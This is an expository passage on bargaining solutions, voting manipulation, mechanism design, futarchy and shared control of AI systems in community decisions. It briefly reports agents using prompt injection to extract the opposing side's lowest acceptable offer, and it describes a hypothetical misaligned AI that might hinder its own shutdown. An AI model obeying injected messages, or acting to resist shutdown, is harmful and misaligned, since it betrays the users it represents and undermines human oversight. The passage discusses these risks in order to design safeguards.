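*Population monotonicity* requires that no existing party gain when newcomers join without bringing new resources, because everyone should help accommodate them. In "The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population" (1983), William Thomson proved that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies this requirement together with some standard conditions.

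*Stability* requires that if some parties take their agreed shares and leave, and the others bargain again over what remains, the others reach the same result as before. In "Stability and the Nash Solution" (1988), Terje Lensberg proved that this condition, together with the Pareto condition, equal treatment of the parties and scale invariance, leads to Nash's solution. Someone who dislikes Nash's independence condition can therefore reach the same formula without it.

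A decision about where to put the wall shows the conflict. Suppose Ada wants it further inland to leave room for the riverside path, while Ben wants it at the water's edge to save his garden. Their gains always add up to 100 points. Both solutions put the wall in the middle. Dev, who lives downstream, then joins the talks. He also wants the wall further inland, to give floodwater more room, and his gain always equals Ada's.

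| | Ada | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Dev joins, under both solutions | 50 | 50 | – |
| After Dev joins, Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| After Dev joins, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Nash's solution violates population monotonicity, because Ada gains from Dev's arrival. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates stability. Suppose the parties have accepted it, and Dev leaves with a promise of his 50 points. Ben can then gain at most 50, while Ada could still gain up to 100. If Ada and Ben bargain again, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives Ada 66.7 points and Ben 33.3. Under Nash's solution, Dev's promised 66.7 points limit Ben to 33.3, and bargaining again does not change the outcome.

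Moving the wall inland when a second person wants it there seems reasonable, so the Nash solution is better if Dev is a real neighbour with his own interests. If Ada invented him, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is safer. It would leave the wall in the middle even if fifty more people joined her side, whether they were real or invented. It does not protect against invented parties when the group is dividing money, because both solutions give three equal claimants a third each.

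While it is still disputed who counts as a party, a system could calculate the deal for each possible list of parties. If only Dev's inclusion is in question, the system can tell Ada and Ben that including him would move the wall by a sixth of the available distance under Nash's solution.

### Tests with people and AI systems

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the option with the highest product of gains or the one with the highest total. They described three equally large groups and three health proposals, and asked people to choose the "best compromise". One scenario concerned the reduction in the cost of a medical visit:

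| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

In the main set of scenarios where the rules disagreed, people without charts chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the highest total in 37. With charts, they chose the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, even when the chart displayed the totals. The product also matched people's choices better than rules that subtract a penalty for inequality or consider only the worst-off group.

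These participants judged a compromise between other people and had no power to refuse it, so the study supports the product as a measure of fairness more than as a prediction of how people bargain. All were adults in the United States, and they saw every group's exact gains, which real groups rarely know. The choice of rule may also matter less often than the example suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets, the rules disagreed in 0.7 to 15 percent of cases.

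The study also tested language models that are now obsolete. When the two rules selected different proposals, GPT-4 chose the product rule's proposal more often than people did. But in some scenarios where both rules selected the same proposal, GPT-4 often chose a different one, and smaller models' choices were closer to random. A system that uses a bargaining rule should therefore calculate the result instead of asking a language model for a fair compromise.

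Later tests had AI agents negotiate with each other. In "Advancing AI Negotiations" (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to get better results, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions to the other side's model in an ordinary message. A member could get a worse deal if such a message made their agent reveal the lowest offer they would accept.

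The deal people get can also depend on which model bargains for them. In "The Automated but Risky Game" (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models buy and sell consumer goods for their users. Some models got much better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. In "Magentic Marketplace" (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that buyers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a fast seller had a large advantage over one with a better offer. If Ada could afford a better agent than Carla, their talks would no longer meet Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill. A shared system that applied the same formula to everyone would remove this advantage if the members gave it accurate information.

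Researchers have tested AI mediators less on this kind of problem. "ProMediate" (2025), by Ziyi Liu and colleagues, simulated negotiations between several parties and compared mediators that decided when to step in. In the hardest cases, a mediator designed to track the social side of the talks increased consensus somewhat more than a generic assistant did. But language models played the negotiators, and consensus is a weaker result than a deal that real people would sign when they could go to court instead.

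## Incentives to report honestly and to stay in the group

Suppose the panel of nine votes by plurality on the high wall, the meadow plan and no barrier. If everyone votes honestly, the wall wins with four votes. The two downstream households like the meadow best and the wall least. If they vote for no barrier instead, that option wins by five votes to four, and they get their second choice. A system that treats these ballots as honest will record the meadow as nobody's first choice.

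The methods in the earlier sections mostly assume that members tell the system the truth and accept the result. Both assumptions can fail when members can gain by lying or by rejecting the result.

### Strategic voting

Allan Gibbard, in "Manipulation of Voting Schemes" (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that no reasonable voting rule can always prevent *strategic voting*, in which a member submits a false ranking to get a better result. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from members' rankings, without using chance, when at least three options can win. Every such rule except a dictatorship allows a member to benefit from strategic voting in at least one situation.

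The theorem has two useful exceptions. The first is a choice between only two options, where nobody gains by voting against their favourite under majority rule. The second is when preferences are single-peaked. For example, the seven members with different favourite wall heights could each submit a number, and the system could pick the median, 1.5 metres. The member who wants 3 metres gains nothing by asking for 10, because the median stays the same. If the system used the average, the same lie would raise the wall from about 1.4 to 2.4 metres.

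Members usually need to know how others will vote before they can vote strategically, so a system can make strategic voting harder by keeping running totals secret until the vote closes. "The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election" (John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick, 1989) showed that, for some voting rules, even finding a useful false ballot can be computationally hard. This difficulty gives little protection when the residents of a street choose between three options, because an AI agent voting for a resident could try every ranking.

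### The Clarke tax

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile where voting rules cannot. Edward Clarke proposed such a scheme in "Multipart Pricing of Public Goods" (1971). Each member reports how much the barrier is worth to them in money, using a negative number for a loss, and the association builds it if the total is positive. Any member whose answer changes the decision pays a tax equal to what the others lose from the change.

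| | Value of the barrier | Total for the other two | Decision without this member | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | +30 | −25 | Do not build | 25 |
| Second member | +10 | −5 | Do not build | 5 |
| Third member | −35 | +40 | Build | 0 |

The total is +5, so the association builds the barrier. The first member pays a tax of 25 for a barrier worth 30 to him. He can't reduce the tax by giving a lower number, because it depends only on the others' answers, and any answer below 25 would stop the barrier. Exaggerating wouldn't help him either. If the barrier were worth only 20 to him, claiming 30 would get it built, but he would still pay 25.

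The association cannot simply hand back the 30 it collects, because a member could then gain by lying. If it divided the money equally, the third member would get 10, but she could raise her share to about 12.7 by claiming that the barrier costs her 39 instead of 35. The association would still build, and the other two would pay 29 and 9. If the money leaves the group instead, the members end up 25 worse off in total than if they had never considered a barrier. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no scheme can always choose the option with the highest total value, make honesty every member's best policy whatever the others report, and keep all the money in the group.

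Members can also cheat together. If the first two both claim 100, the barrier would go ahead even if either claim were removed, so neither member pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same. The tax also measures value in money, so a wealthy owner's preferences may count for more than those of a tenant who cares just as much.

### Honesty when either side can refuse

The third member loses 35 and gets no compensation, so she would reject the Clarke tax if she could. Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite studied what happens when everyone can refuse, in "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (1983). A buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, and either might value it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

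- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- Each party does best on average by being honest, if the other is honest.
- Both parties are willing to take part.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

Suppose the association wants to buy a strip of Ben's garden. The strip could be worth anything from 0 to 100 points to each side, with every value equally likely. Both sides name a price, and if the association's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The association then has a reason to offer less than the strip is worth to it, and Ben has a reason to ask for more than it is worth to him. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a solution in 1983 in which the buyer offers two thirds of what the strip is worth to it, plus 8.3 points, and the seller asks for two thirds of what it is worth to him, plus 25. If the strip is worth 60 to the association and 40 to Ben, the association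 offers about 48 and Ben asks for about 52. The deal fails, although the two sides would have gained 20 points in total by trading.

Under this solution, the parties trade only if the buyer values the strip at least 25 points more than the seller does. They get about 84 percent of the possible gains on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better in this case.

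A perfectly trustworthy AI mediator faces the same limit, because each party can still gain by misleading it. It can do better only if the conditions change, for example if it has independent evidence of what the strip is worth to Ben, or if the city subsidises the purchase. Starting with shared ownership also helps. In "Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently" (1987), Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that partners with roughly equal shares can, without a subsidy, give an asset to whichever of them values it most. Equal partners don't know in advance whether they will end up buying or selling, so they have less reason to overstate or understate what the asset is worth to them.

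### Paying for honest probabilities

Members can also misreport their beliefs. A *proper scoring rule* pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, has this property. Suppose the association pays each member £100 minus £100 times their score. Ada believes the chance of a flood is 30 percent. If she reports 30 percent, she expects 0.3 × £51 + 0.7 × £91 = £79. If she reports 10 or 50 percent, she expects £75.

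Small changes to the formula can remove this property. If the association uses the plain difference instead of its square, Ada expects £58 for reporting 30 percent and £70 for reporting zero, so she would do best to report no risk of a flood.

Members who care about the decision may misreport even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the association averages Ada's and Ben's estimates and builds the barrier if the average is above 20 percent. Their honest reports of 30 and 10 percent average exactly 20, so it doesn't build. If Ada reports 50 percent instead, the average rises to 30 and the association builds. The lie costs her an expected £4, so she gains from it if the barrier is worth more than that to her.

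Scoring also requires an observed outcome. Ada and Ben might wait up to ten years for their payments, and if the barrier isn't built, nobody will learn whether it would have held. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a recent proposal for markets that pay people without waiting for a verifiable outcome. But it concludes that such markets can elicit truthful reports only if participants share a common prior, and members who disagree about the river may not share one.

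### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, for example, £1 if a flood comes. A price of 20p suggests a probability of about 20 percent, so Ada would buy and Ben would sell. Small groups may have too few traders for this to work. The economist Robin Hanson designed a version in which a sponsor pays each person for improving the previous forecast. With Brier scores and the same £100 scale, Ada gains £15 if she raises the forecast from 20 to 30 percent and a flood comes, and loses £5 if it doesn't. By her own estimate, she expects to gain £1. The sponsor can lose at most £64 from a starting forecast of 20 percent, however many people trade.

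Hanson also proposed using such markets to make decisions, an idea he calls *futarchy*. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces it to an article he published in 1999. The association could apply it like this:

1. Members vote on a measure of success, such as the average value of a home on the street in five years, after subtracting the levy.
2. Traders predict this measure in two markets, one for the case where the association builds the barrier and one for the case where it does not.
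3. The association chooses the option with the higher prediction.
4. It cancels all trades in the other market and pays out on the chosen one when the result is known.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that the market for the rejected option has to close because its condition can never come true. The proposal uses different procedures for the two kinds of disagreement. Carla could express her aims by voting on the measure, and Ben could bet on his view of the river.

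The best-known objection is that these prices may not show what a decision would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, puts it in terms of conditional probability. If you observe an event, that can tell you something about the world that would not be true if you had brought the event about yourself. Suppose the river is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and home values depend on the barrier as follows:

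| | With barrier | Without barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous river | £200,000 | £150,000 |
| Safe river | £290,000 | £300,000 |
| Average | £245,000 | £225,000 |

On average, the barrier adds £20,000 to a home's value. But if traders expect the association to see a survey before it decides, and to build only if the river is dangerous, they will predict home values of £200,000 with the barrier and £300,000 without it. Someone who read the difference between these prices as the barrier's effect would conclude that it lowers the value of each home by £100,000.

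In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea might affect both Hillary Clinton's chance of winning an election and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. A prediction market would then link her victory to an attack, even if electing her did not make one more likely.

Bolton Bailey tested the problem with two coins. Coin A had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always landed heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. Participants traded contracts that paid $1 for heads, and they would learn which kind of coin B they had a day before trading closed. The organiser would then flip the coin with the higher price and cancel trades on the other. Participants bid the price of coin B far above that of coin A. Its buyers expected to win if it always landed heads and to get their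 money back if it always landed tails.

Hanson accepts that such prices are misleading but thinks groups can avoid the problem, which arises when new information arrives after traders set prices but before the group decides. He recommends that groups let people with inside information about the decision trade in the markets, and that they announce the decision's timing just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, each market can include the option of waiting. The association could therefore publish the survey before trading opens and decide as soon as trading closes. This works if the association controls when information arrives, but a leaked survey could still distort the prices.

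Traders can also profit by steering the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may gain by causing a worse choice. Suppose a trader knows that the better of two wall designs has an 80 percent chance of working and the worse has 70 percent, but the markets put them at 75 and 40 percent. If she corrects both prices, the association picks the better design and she expects to earn 25p on the £100 scale. If she instead leaves the better design at 75 percent and raises the worse one to 76 percent, the association picks the worse design and she expects to earn £8.64, provided nobody trades after her.

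Yiling Chen's follow-up work shows that randomising the decision can restore the incentive to report honestly. Every option needs some chance of being chosen, and payments must be larger when an unlikely option is chosen. A company testing website layouts could accept this, but the residents would be reluctant to risk randomly selecting a wall they expect to fail.

### A trial with play money

Optimism, a blockchain network whose users help govern it, tested futarchy between March and June 2025. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, a prediction market and the network's grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22. The aim was to find the projects that would attract the most new deposits over 84 days. Each one chosen would receive 100,000 of the network's tokens. The 430 forecasters who remained after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots traded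 with play money.

The market and the council chose two of the same projects. The market's five projects attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. The market also chose the worst performer of all the selected projects. Its predictions for its own five totaled about $239 million, roughly $200 million too high. Forecasters risked nothing by guessing high, and anyone who wanted a project to win a grant had a reason to guess high.

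A participant in the council's vote objected that the council was a poor comparison because it had received little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to gather information as it normally would. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* also compared projects just above and below the market's cutoff. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for the projects' earlier growth.

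This is weak evidence for futarchy, since one unusual project determined the result of the comparison, but it is better evidence that play money and open registration produce unreliable probabilities and attract false identities. The Uniswap Foundation started a second pilot in July 2025 (Geer, 2025), and Optimism hoped to learn from it how such markets work without play money.

The trial also exposed a risk in the first step of futarchy. Forecasters ranked one project first, but its deposits on the relevant networks stayed at zero, apparently because of confusion about which deposits counted. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* warns that a few people may determine the details and values built into a market even if the whole group approved using it.

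### Private channels to the system

Members may hide the truth from one another even when they would tell it to a neutral system. A tenant, for example, might not want her landlord to know the highest rent she could afford. Critch and Krueger suggest letting stakeholders speak to the system privately, so that they don't have to fear offending others, being punished for unusual preferences or being exploited for their mistakes.

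The system's decision can still reveal how members voted. If the association announces that a vote among three residents went two to one, whoever lost knows how the other two voted. Critch and Krueger suggest adapting *differential privacy*, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. In a simple version, each member privately tosses a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A supporter then says "yes" 75 percent of the time and an opponent 25 percent, so a single "yes" is weak evidence of support. The system can estimate total support from the share of "yes" answers. With 90 voters, however, the estimate would typically be off by about eight people, enough to reverse a result of 49 to 41.

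Privacy also prevents members from checking one another's claims. Omar could tell the system that the barrier would not hold, and no other engineer would be able to correct him. The association could reduce this problem by keeping members' preferences private but requiring them to share evidence about the river openly.

A group may also need privacy from the system itself. Critch and Krueger describe a committee member who suspects that a powerful AI system is misaligned and wants to propose shutting it down. If the system might find out and make shutdown harder, she may say nothing. Critch and Krueger therefore want committees to be able to meet where the system cannot observe them.

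But they also want systems to model how a committee deliberates. A committee can't specify everything, so a useful system may have to work out what the members would decide in a much longer meeting. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that these two aims conflict and leave the conflict for future research. As a partial solution, the system could study the association's discussions about the barrier but have no access to discussions about the system itself. Even so, a system that models the members well might predict that they are losing confidence in it without access to those discussions.

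Critch and Krueger also suggest training systems to ignore any private discussions they come across. But the committee might then not notice a leak, because the system would behave as if nothing had happened. If someone later disabled that safeguard, the system would already have the information. Physical separation and ordinary computer security therefore seem safer as the main protection.

### Joining a plan and staying in it

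A *participation constraint* requires that a member do at least as well inside an arrangement as outside it. A plan can meet this constraint ex ante, when members sign, but violate it ex post, when they know what has happened.

In the conditional wall example, Ben thought the river had only a 20 percent chance of passing the mark. He would lose 10 points from raising the wall if it did, and we assume he expected to gain 5 points if it did not. By his own estimate the plan was worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so he signed. The river then passes the mark. Ben now loses 10 points if he stays, so he will leave if he loses nothing by leaving.

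Ada can foresee this. The plan appealed to her because she thought the river would probably pass the mark, in which case she would get the wall. But if Ben can leave freely, she has to give him at least 10 points to stay, and the wall is worth only 5 to her. The wall therefore stays low, and the plan no longer offers the bet that made it attractive to both of them.

A deposit can solve the problem. If Ben deposits 12 points at the start and forfeits them by leaving, he does better to stay and lose 10. He gets the deposit back if he stays, so the plan is still worth 2 points to him when he signs. But people without savings can't pay large deposits, and a group that holds such deposits can treat its members badly without losing anyone. A safer plan would also limit how much a member can lose, even if this makes the bet less attractive.

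When nobody can enforce a deal, its terms have to change as members become tempted to leave. In "Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment" (2002), Ethan Ligon, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall modelled villages where households help one another after bad harvests. A household with a good harvest may prefer to leave and keep everything. In the best arrangement that can last, that household's share rises just enough to make it stay, and remains at that level until another household is tempted to leave. The model fitted data from Indian villages better than a model in which households always kept their promises. A shared AI system without enforceable commitments would also have to give more weight to whichever member is about to leave, whether or not that member had predicted events well.

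### Vetoes

A veto protects members from decisions they can't accept, but many vetoes can stop almost everything. If each of 90 households has a 99 percent chance of accepting a fair plan, independently of the others, there is only a 40 percent chance that all of them accept it. Members also have a reason to refuse good plans in the hope of a better offer. "Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents" (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that when every member has a veto and only they know what a project is worth to them, a large group may have almost no chance of funding it, even if it is worth the cost.

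Vetoes can be limited instead of absolute. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study *collective consent*, the question of which options a society should permit before anyone chooses between them. Each voter ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. The paper gives three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

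Proportional vetoes let minorities block options in proportion to their size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s* of the options to it. Suppose an association is considering ten designs, and 30 of its 90 voters are tenants who rank the designs identically. As a third of the voters, the tenants can block the three designs they like least if they find them unacceptable.

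This rule can still permit a design that most people reject, if those people disagree about everything else. Dong and colleagues propose a second version, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who accept the option. If the other 60 voters accept a design, the tenants' share becomes 30/60, which is enough to block their bottom four. If more than half of all voters reject an option, they can always block it. To cover the third reason, Dong and colleagues add a step that compares the remaining options in pairs. If there are options that everyone accepts, only those remain after this step.

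One of the five datasets used to test the rules contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark responses as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, permitting whatever a majority accepted left in at least one response that a minority should have been able to block. The first veto rule permitted a response without majority support in 52 cases. The second version avoided both failures in all five datasets, as the theory guarantees.

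Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful and leave incentives to future work. That is a serious gap, because only people who call an option unacceptable can help to block it. A tenant who could tolerate a design therefore has a reason to call it unacceptable. Adding options can also change the outcome. Suppose the tenants would block one harmful design out of ten, and the contractor submits ten near-copies of it. Under the first veto rule, the tenants can block six of the 20 designs, so five of the 11 harmful versions remain.

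### Exit and shared control

Exit terms can also cause deadlock when each departure raises the cost for those who remain. Suppose a barrier costs 105 points and is worth 60 to one owner, 50 to a second and 34 to a third. Its total value is 144, so the three should build it. With equal shares, each pays 35, and the third owner leaves to avoid a net loss of one point. The other two would then have to pay 52.5 each, so the second leaves as well. The first won't pay 105 alone, so the barrier isn't built. Different cost shares could have prevented this, but they would have given the owners a reason to understate what the barrier is worth to them.

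A group can discourage exit with a notice period, a fee or continued liability for costs the group has already agreed to. These terms make plans more reliable, but they also weaken a member's main protection against mistreatment, which is the ability to leave. A reasonable compromise is to let members leave future projects freely but hold them to their share of contracts the group has already signed. Like the company bylaws that Critch and Krueger cite, these terms work best if members agree on them before anyone wants to leave.

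Members can also share control over whether the system runs. Critch and Krueger mention doing this by requiring several passwords, using cryptography to divide a computation between parties, or physically separating the parts of a trained model. They imagine two AI developers exchanging some control over each other's use of a risky technology.

The number of keys a system requires determines which failures are likely. If three residents hold keys and each is available 95 percent of the time, a system that needs all three can run about 86 percent of the time. A system that needs only two can run more than 99 percent of the time, but two residents can then use it against the third.

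The households face a similar choice about who can shut the system down. If all 90 must agree, a household that benefits from a fault can keep the system running. If any household can stop it, and each has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 60 percent. A sudden stop can also be dangerous when the system controls flood gates. Critch and Krueger see this as an argument against building systems whose unexpected shutdown would cause widespread harm. On this street, a single resident might be able to pause the system and return the gates to manual control, while a permanent shutdown would require a vote.

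### Accepting a decision one opposed

Most groups can't make every decision worthwhile for the people who lose, so they depend on what political scientists call *losers' consent*, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the result as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI could help with this. In the study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Each participant then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

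Fulay and colleagues varied two things. About half the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and views. Separately, about half saw a map that arranged other people by how strongly the system predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the map had to open three profiles from different parts of it, where they could read and hear excerpts from those people's interviews.

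The map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.06). People who had taken the interview felt more heard, but the map raised their trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly when they lost. The map had no detectable effect on support for the policies.

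The participants' losses were not real, so what they said about complying may not match what they would do when a levy arrives. To make the map match the simulated result, Fulay and colleagues selected profiles of real people so that average support went against each participant. Trust still rose, which suggests that a dishonest organiser could use the same method to make a minority's decision look popular. Some participants were suspicious and asked for evidence of who had voted and why. An association could respond by letting an independent person check the ballots and the selection of profiles.

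People who work on such tools doubt they are ready for serious conflicts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports on a workshop in Seoul on 5 July 2026, where 57 participants cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements in a Polis poll. Participants agreed most widely that the majority of today's AI tools for cooperation will fail when real political incentives come into play. The statement they rejected most was that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. The poll gathered opinions from people who chose to attend and did not test the tools, but many participants build or study these tools and have little reason to understate how well they work.

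One project at the workshop avoids the hardest cases. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, uses AI to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, and each citizen must confirm the AI's summary before the party receives it. Many of its bills are uncontroversial, such as extending a vaccination programme to men. On divisive questions, the party takes no position, holds a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. The residents could adopt the same rule for the barrier, but in a dispute like theirs, usually nothing would get built.
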